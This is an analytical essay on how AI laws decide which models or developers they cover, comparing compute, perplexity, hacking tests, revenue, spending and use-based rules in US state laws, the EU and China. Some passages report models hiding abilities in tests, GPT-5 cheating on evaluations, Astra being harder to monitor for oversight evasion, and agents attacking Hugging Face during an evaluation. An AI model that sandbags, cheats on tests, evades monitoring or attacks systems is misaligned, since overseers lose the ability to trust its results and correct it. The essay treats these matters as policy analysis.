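These events probably don't legally contradict the order's promise about licensing, though the think tank calls them a stark contradiction. The promise limits only what officials may read into Section 3, and the Commerce Department used a separate power. The events are poor evidence of how the classified threshold works, because the framework didn't exist yet, but they are much better evidence that a company would hesitate to refuse. Ropes & Gray had already given a milder warning that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice.

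The Center also describes covered frontier models as models that match or exceed today's most advanced, which is almost exactly the wording of the Seoul commitments. That is a fair description of frontier models in general, but the order doesn't use it. Coverage under the order depends on hacking ability, so the term could include a mediocre general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at hacking and exclude the best general-purpose model if it is bad at hacking.

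### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. This measure is somewhere between compute and a test of dangerous abilities.

Suppose that a model reads a sentence one word at a time, and before each word assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next:

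loss = −(1/N) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N)

perplexity = 2^loss

Suppose a model gave the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of about 1.33 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

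Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, so we should track improvements in prediction. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be loss values, since perplexity can't go below 1. During this seemingly small drop, the models acquired fluent conversation, then expert-level hacking, and most recently the ability to get results on open mathematical problems.

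Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Altman and Brockman also called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

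A limit on perplexity would also catch models that improve through better algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this argument from a commentator at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commentator adds that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

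Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), cites a comparison from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore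 have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by adjusting the training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Perplexity is calculated from the logarithm of that probability, so the model's perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick immediately, but subtler ones are harder to judge, such as changing how text is split into tokens or training for a goal other than predicting the next token.

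The last drawback is that a limit only on pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as their makers intended. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

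Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models that anyone can download and whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on pre-training could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pre-training would work harder on other ways of improving their models.

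Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry that a company under a limit would keep discovering better training methods and leave them unused. If the company then broke the limit, or a thief passed the methods to a rival, progress could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal as something companies could adopt soon and amend later, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not name a third party to do this or give a figure for the first limit.

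Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability would have ranked o3 and GPT-4.5 correctly. The other two measures are closer to what people fear but harder to assess. A model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability in a test, and the records that would show how much AI speeds up research belong to the companies subject to the limit.

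## Rules defined by harm, use or size of developer

Measures of a model, such as compute, hacking tests and perplexity, go out of date. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill based on a training threshold of 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by using more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Lawmakers can avoid this problem by basing rules on the harm AI could cause, where people use it, or who builds it.

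### Four kinds of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts thresholds by what they measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Before training | Misses small firms with dangerous models |
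| The cost of the model, in money or compute | $100 million of computing; 10^26 operations | Roughly, before training | Ignores how people use the model |
| The model's abilities | A score on a hacking test | Once there is a model to test | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | 10,000 business users | After release | Comes too late for rules about training |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to base a law's scope on its purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount, while one meant to prevent misuse should use model capabilities. They also want outsiders to be able to check whether a law applies to a company. Under an earlier AI policy in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

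None of the four kinds measures harm directly, because nobody can count the harm a model has done before it exists. The American state laws use harm for a different purpose.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, aims at "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
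- That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

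The law's definition of a catastrophe excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition and exclusions, under an amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the model's conduct as alternatives in its summary, but each statute requires both.

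This makes the definition narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, directs the attack itself and causes $2 billion in damage. The damage is large enough, but the attack doesn't meet the condition about cyberattacks because people were in charge throughout. An earlier draft would have covered it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the bill then listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among a model's dangerous capabilities. Dropping "assist" excluded the most common way for AI to contribute to hacking.

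The July draft counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. Under that wording, twenty linked thefts of $100 million each would have passed the $1 billion mark. Under the final law, whether they pass it depends on whether a court treats them as one incident. Legislators did widen the definition in one respect, by lowering the required number of casualties from 100 to 50.

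Developers must look for risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk only if they have trained a model with enough compute. The largest of these developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify capabilities that could pose such a risk, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers must publish a basic report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including a harmless one.

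Because the definition concerns risk, an incident can matter even if it falls below the law's threshold. Unless the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused more than $1 billion in damage, it was not a catastrophe under SB 53. But it was good evidence that a larger attack of the same kind is foreseeable, and OpenAI's next assessment should treat it as such evidence.

The duty to report incidents is less demanding. A developer must report a death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a case where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this a high bar for reporting and warn that governments may therefore learn less about future dangers.

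### Rules about uses

The EU AI Act regulates particular uses of AI as well as general-purpose models. Article 5 bans some uses, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scraping photographs of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk uses are lawful but come with conditions. The Act lists areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to supervise it. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed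 many of these rules.

The Act's categories apply to systems, meaning products with a purpose, and one model can be used in many systems. Suppose a French hospital pays for access to a single model. If the hospital uses it to tidy the wording of staff newsletters, the Act imposes almost no requirements. A chatbot that books appointments must make clear to patients that they are dealing with a machine. A system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first is high-risk, and one that monitors nurses' faces for signs of boredom is illegal. The model's training compute does not affect any of these classifications, though its developer may have separate duties if the model poses systemic risk.

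Rules about uses can stay relevant as technology changes, because a rule on hiring can cover both a simple scoring program and the newest frontier model. They can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems materially affected people's access to jobs and services. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A judge might have rejected that reading, but a small firm would not want to rely on that happening. The European Act reduces the problem by exempting some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and by placing most of the obligations on the provider.

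The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, grades an AI system's risk by the setting it is used in, how capable it is and how widely people use it. A model that helps run a power grid could therefore rank above a more capable one that recommends films. The framework is guidance, so a grade doesn't by itself expose a company to a fine.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install a model on a customer's servers in Brazil, but not to offer that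 customer access to the model on servers in China.

### From the cost of training to the developer's revenue

American legislators first tried to single out the biggest developers by how much they spent on a model. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered a company that fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

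The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) imposed duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The total included only each model's final training run, not failed runs or experiments.

| Text | Who has the main duties | Harm it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of attack, $500 million in damage; other harms as grave |
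| RAISE Act, first version (2025) | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |

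SB 53 had no revenue test at first. The July 2025 committee analysis proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had raised it to $500 million to accommodate the bill's opponents, and had dropped a requirement for independent audits. In Illinois, the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 follows the California and New York models (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), but it requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

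Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run, which the developer has to estimate from market prices. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a rich parent company can't stay under the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the figure comes from the previous calendar year, so the classification can lag behind a developer's growth. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a "large frontier developer" only in January 2028.

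Three months before California adopted its revenue tier, Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic tests of company size. Such tests may cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, and may miss small firms, such as DeepSeek, that have influential models. California avoided the first problem by applying the revenue test only to frontier developers, but it did not address small firms whose models stay below the compute threshold.

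### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and let the size of the company decide who is covered, with no test of any particular model. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drug making. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole institution.

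They argue that much of the danger comes from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful algorithm, or hire a saboteur. It might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them, which are far more dangerous together than apart. Rules based on examining models one at a time would miss these risks.

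If legal duties began when a developer found a dangerous property in its model, the developer would also have a reason not to look for one.

The paper's sample wording for a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is a better test than revenue for AI companies, because a laboratory can operate on investors' money for years. Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to sell nothing before it builds a safe superintelligence, could train an enormous model without coming near $500 million in revenue. Counting planned spending also avoids having to wait for last year's accounts.

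The sample law still has to describe the research it covers. It refers to work aimed at models with "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is close to a definition of AGI. A company could try to avoid the law by saying that its models were meant to do something more modest. That would be hard for a company with a billion-dollar budget for general-purpose models to defend, so the vague wording is less of a problem here than it would be in a rule about a single model.

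SB 53 is already partly a law about companies. The frameworks it requires must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. These duties would also make sense if the law applied to developers based on their spending.

### One retailer, one start-up and one hospital

Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in revenue and an AI research budget of $50 million trains a small general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^24 operations. A start-up with $20 million in revenue spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI research in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. Both companies operate in California and New York and sell access to their models in Europe, where the French hospital buys from one of them.

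| Rule | Retailer | Start-up | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, first version | Not covered | Full duties | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Basic duties | Basic duties, plus those for systemic risk | Not covered |
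| EU rules for uses | Depends on the products it offers | Depends on the products it offers | Depends on what it does with the model |

The hospital's duties depend on how it gets its triage system, not on which model it buys. If it buys a finished system, the seller has most of the duties. If it turns a general chatbot into a triage system on its own, it can become the provider and take on those duties, probably without the staff to carry them out.

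Under SB 53, the start-up must publish a short report on its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The fines in the amended RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, and Singer and Phillips-Robins describe California's fines the same way. The main reason for sparing small companies is the burden of compliance, but a firm that has just spent $150 million on one training run could afford to write down how it tests its model for bioweapons risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a better reason for high thresholds in general, which is that regulators have little time and expertise and should spend them on the few developers at the frontier. But that reason doesn't support exempting this start-up, which is at the frontier by their own test.

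A newcomer with a cheap but dangerous model would escape the state laws entirely. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The July draft of SB 53 partly addressed this problem by requiring the attorney general to send the legislature a plan promptly if he found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law replaced that duty with a yearly review of the definitions. Restoring the duty would place no burden on start-ups until there was evidence that they might create such a risk.

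Rules about uses have the opposite gap, because they apply only once somebody puts AI to use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any hospital, bank or employer was involved, so Europe's list of high-risk uses barely applied. Stealing a model during training doesn't involve using it for hiring or credit either. Some faults that arise in training also stay hidden from later users. A hospital can check whether a triage system puts patients in a sensible order, but it has no practical way to find out whether the underlying model learned to deceive its developer.

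## Whether compute or testing better identifies the most capable models

The American state laws don't cover a newcomer whose dangerous model was trained with little compute, because they apply only to models above a set number of training operations. Any rule for sorting models can cover harmless ones or miss dangerous ones. Compute thresholds and tests misclassify different models, and enough evidence has built up since 2024 to compare the two methods.

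### How many models the thresholds cover

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, reports that about 20 models appeared to be above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and that no known model was above 10^26. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of AI models, has since listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so both counts are higher by now. For example, the list doesn't include Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes elsewhere as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

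These counts are rough. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of training data. For many of the others, Epoch fits a curve to the benchmark scores of models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate another model's compute from its scores. Outsiders' counts of models above a compute threshold therefore depend partly on test results. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

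Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how fast the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 90% ranges for the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run in each future year, which depends on spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of smaller models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it has been since 2010.

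| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and perhaps 22 more | 2 | Epoch AI's list |
| Start of 2027 | – | 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| Start of 2028 | – | 80 | Epoch AI's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI's forecast |

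The figures in brackets come from two scenarios, one where AI investment levels off and one where it booms. Epoch's forecast includes only notable models. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one, so a law that counted variants separately would cover more models.

Epoch's median forecast is that by early 2028, California's threshold will cover more than twice as many models as Epoch found above the European threshold in mid-2025. Regulators could still process a hundred notifications a year, but they could hardly examine a hundred models closely. Epoch concludes that governments will have to raise the thresholds or expand the agencies that apply them.

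A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a steady number of new models each year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Epoch AI uses a similar rule in its database, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out (*AI Models*).

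However, a moving threshold stops covering models that are still as dangerous as before. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After another year at that rate, the largest run would be 2.5 × 10^27 and the threshold 2.5 × 10^26. A company could then release a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and have no duties, although the same model would have been at twice the threshold a year earlier. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' runs, which most companies keep secret. A regulator could solve that problem by publishing a new figure each January.

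### More ability from less training

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer improve a model without crossing a threshold.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a finished model further on selected examples | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
| Reuse | Use an existing model to help train a new one, for instance by distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute |
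| Expansion | Add parameters to a trained model and carry on training | 20–76% less training compute |
| Longer reasoning | Let the finished model do more computation for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer |

The estimates are approximate because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. Even so, a model that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might take only 9 × 10^24 with the full tenfold saving from reuse, which is just below the European threshold.

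Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but have regulators adjust for the compute saved by reuse, so that a reused model could count as if its developer had used up to ten times as much. This would close the gap in principle, but regulators would have to find out how each developer built its model and choose a multiplier for each method. Lawmakers chose compute partly to avoid that kind of inquiry.

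Longer reasoning is harder to fit into a threshold, because the extra computation takes place after the law has classified the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU AI Act nor President Biden's revoked order attached any duty to this computation. The amount also varies by user. Most customers won't pay a thousand times the usual price for a better answer, but a criminal who needs a single working attack might. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

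Ansari adds two routes. Developers can give a modest model tools and a lasting memory, so that much of the system's ability comes from the surrounding software. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on a home computer, where no cloud company can see what it is doing.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, whether or not a developer is trying to avoid a threshold. Published estimates of this progress, which Epoch AI cites, run from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The time it takes for the necessary compute to fall tenfold is therefore between

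ln 10 ÷ ln 5.3 ≈ 1.4 years

and

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.8 ≈ 3.9 years

A dangerous ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could appear one and a half to four years later in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold would cover the first model but not the second. Raising a threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable makes this problem worse. No single threshold can rise with the compute used to train frontier models while also falling with the compute needed to produce a given dangerous ability.

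### Hooker's critique, GPT-5 and Astra

In July 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds that later writers still cite. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that training compute has no stable relationship to risk, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released two months later, was an early example.

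GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a clearer case. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published training compute figures for the two models, but Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less.

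Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards. New methods of teaching models to reason then made the later stages much more productive. In an example Epoch gives with round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an equally good model made with the full tenfold saving on pre-training would have fallen below the European threshold.

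OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and more good training data, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Epoch therefore expected the pause in growth to be short. Compute for the later stages of training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would have matched pre-training compute in eight months. After that, a developer could increase it further only by enlarging the whole training budget. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

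The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, Fried reported in September 2026. That month Astra also ranked first on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*).

Astra is good evidence for compute thresholds, though it is only one model, and OpenAI was comparing the run with its own earlier ones. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute went into Fable 5.1. But the best models of 2026 come from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, so Ansari goes too far in calling it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability, if that means compute no longer matters. GPT-5 showed that compute is a poor way to rank large models, but a threshold only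 has to separate large models from small ones. It fails only when a model below the line is as capable as those above it.

That has happened at least twice, with o1-mini and DeepSeek's models, so Hooker's warning was sound. Even so, California, New York and South Korea have all since adopted compute thresholds.

### Where tests go wrong

Tests have the advantage of measuring the ability that matters. A hacking test's result doesn't depend on whether the model learned to hack through a large training run, distillation or a new algorithm. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on tests, and OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking ability, not the size of its training run.

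Tests are less reliable at identifying the most capable model overall. Epoch's index puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis's index had Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by more than four points. The indexes weight skills differently, so they can both be right. On Epoch's separate scores, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Lawmakers targeting "the most capable models" would have to choose how to weight these skills. One reason to test for particular dangers instead, such as hacking, is that it avoids this choice.

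Testers can also show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a network, better instructions, better tools or another week of attempts might have changed the result, as different software did for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The result depends partly on how hard the testers try, and a developer that would rather its model stayed below a threshold has little reason to try hard.

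The choice of tasks can also change the answer. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 it revised its set of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision cut the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly improvement from roughly tenfold to roughly seventeenfold. METR thought that the new tasks were better and that they probably measured a slightly different trend. Researchers can accept such a change, but if a law imposed duties at a time horizon of 40 hours, the choice of tasks could make a company subject to it months earlier or later.

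Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests. Most tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities models need for AI research were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure, and estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

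At that rate, tasks four times as long as the old ones would last only about seven months, or two doublings, before models caught up. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. Confirming that a task takes 100 hours means paying a skilled person, and preferably more than one, to work on it for two and a half weeks. Saturation is less of a problem for legal thresholds than for research. If the threshold is the ability to break into well-defended networks, a model that passes the test has met it, and the regulator doesn't need to know how much more the model can do. Saturation becomes a problem for regulation when lawmakers want to set a higher threshold and have no test for it.

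A model that recognises a test could deliberately distort the result by hiding an ability or behaving better than it normally does. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases in which GPT-5 had cheated. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so test results can be too high as well as too low.

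That kind of check depends on being able to follow a model's reasoning. According to Fried, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It added that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. The check probably works for now, but it deserves less confidence than it did for GPT-5.

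The most serious weakness of a test as a legal trigger is timing. There is no finished model to test during training, and the testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, so a law that required strict containment only for models that had already passed such an evaluation would have applied too late. Although crude, a compute threshold could have required containment before the evaluation began.

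Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A law based on testing would need a similar rule, and officials would have to decide which updates were large enough to require a new test.

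### Using compute to decide what to test

Compute thresholds tend to cover too many models. Epoch's list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although their compute estimates are speculative. Video generators can produce convincing fakes but can't hack into a bank. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that, according to Epoch, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

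Including a harmless model by mistake does little harm if its developer only has to notify a regulator and run tests. Missing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could be far worse. It therefore makes sense to set a fairly low compute threshold that triggers only light duties, and to impose heavy duties only when tests find something dangerous.

This is the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler recommend, and most later writers accept some version of it. Ansari criticizes compute thresholds but still calls them a useful first screen. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Bommasani and colleagues go a little further, advising lawmakers to provide for changing the number and for replacing the measure itself if it stops working.

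An example with invented figures shows a flaw in a simple two-stage system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 general-purpose models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 115 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. A thorough test identifies 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Method | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
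|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Tests on every model | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| Compute, then tests | 115 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Compute or another warning sign, then tests | 160 | 16 | 4 | 7 |

Testing only the models above the compute threshold spares nearly all the harmless models, but it misses a larger number of dangerous ones than either method alone, because a dangerous model must both exceed the threshold and show its ability in the test to be caught. In the last row, regulators also test 45 smaller models that have unusually high benchmark scores or very many users. The example is based on the generous assumption that these include the other five dangerous models. The system then does as well as testing every model, with less than a sixth of the work.

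European law already has the additional route, since the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. California and New York have no equivalent, though an early draft of SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, came close. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. Under that wording, the compute threshold would have fallen as algorithms improved, without any amendment. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, which they can do only roughly, and the final bill used a numerical threshold instead.

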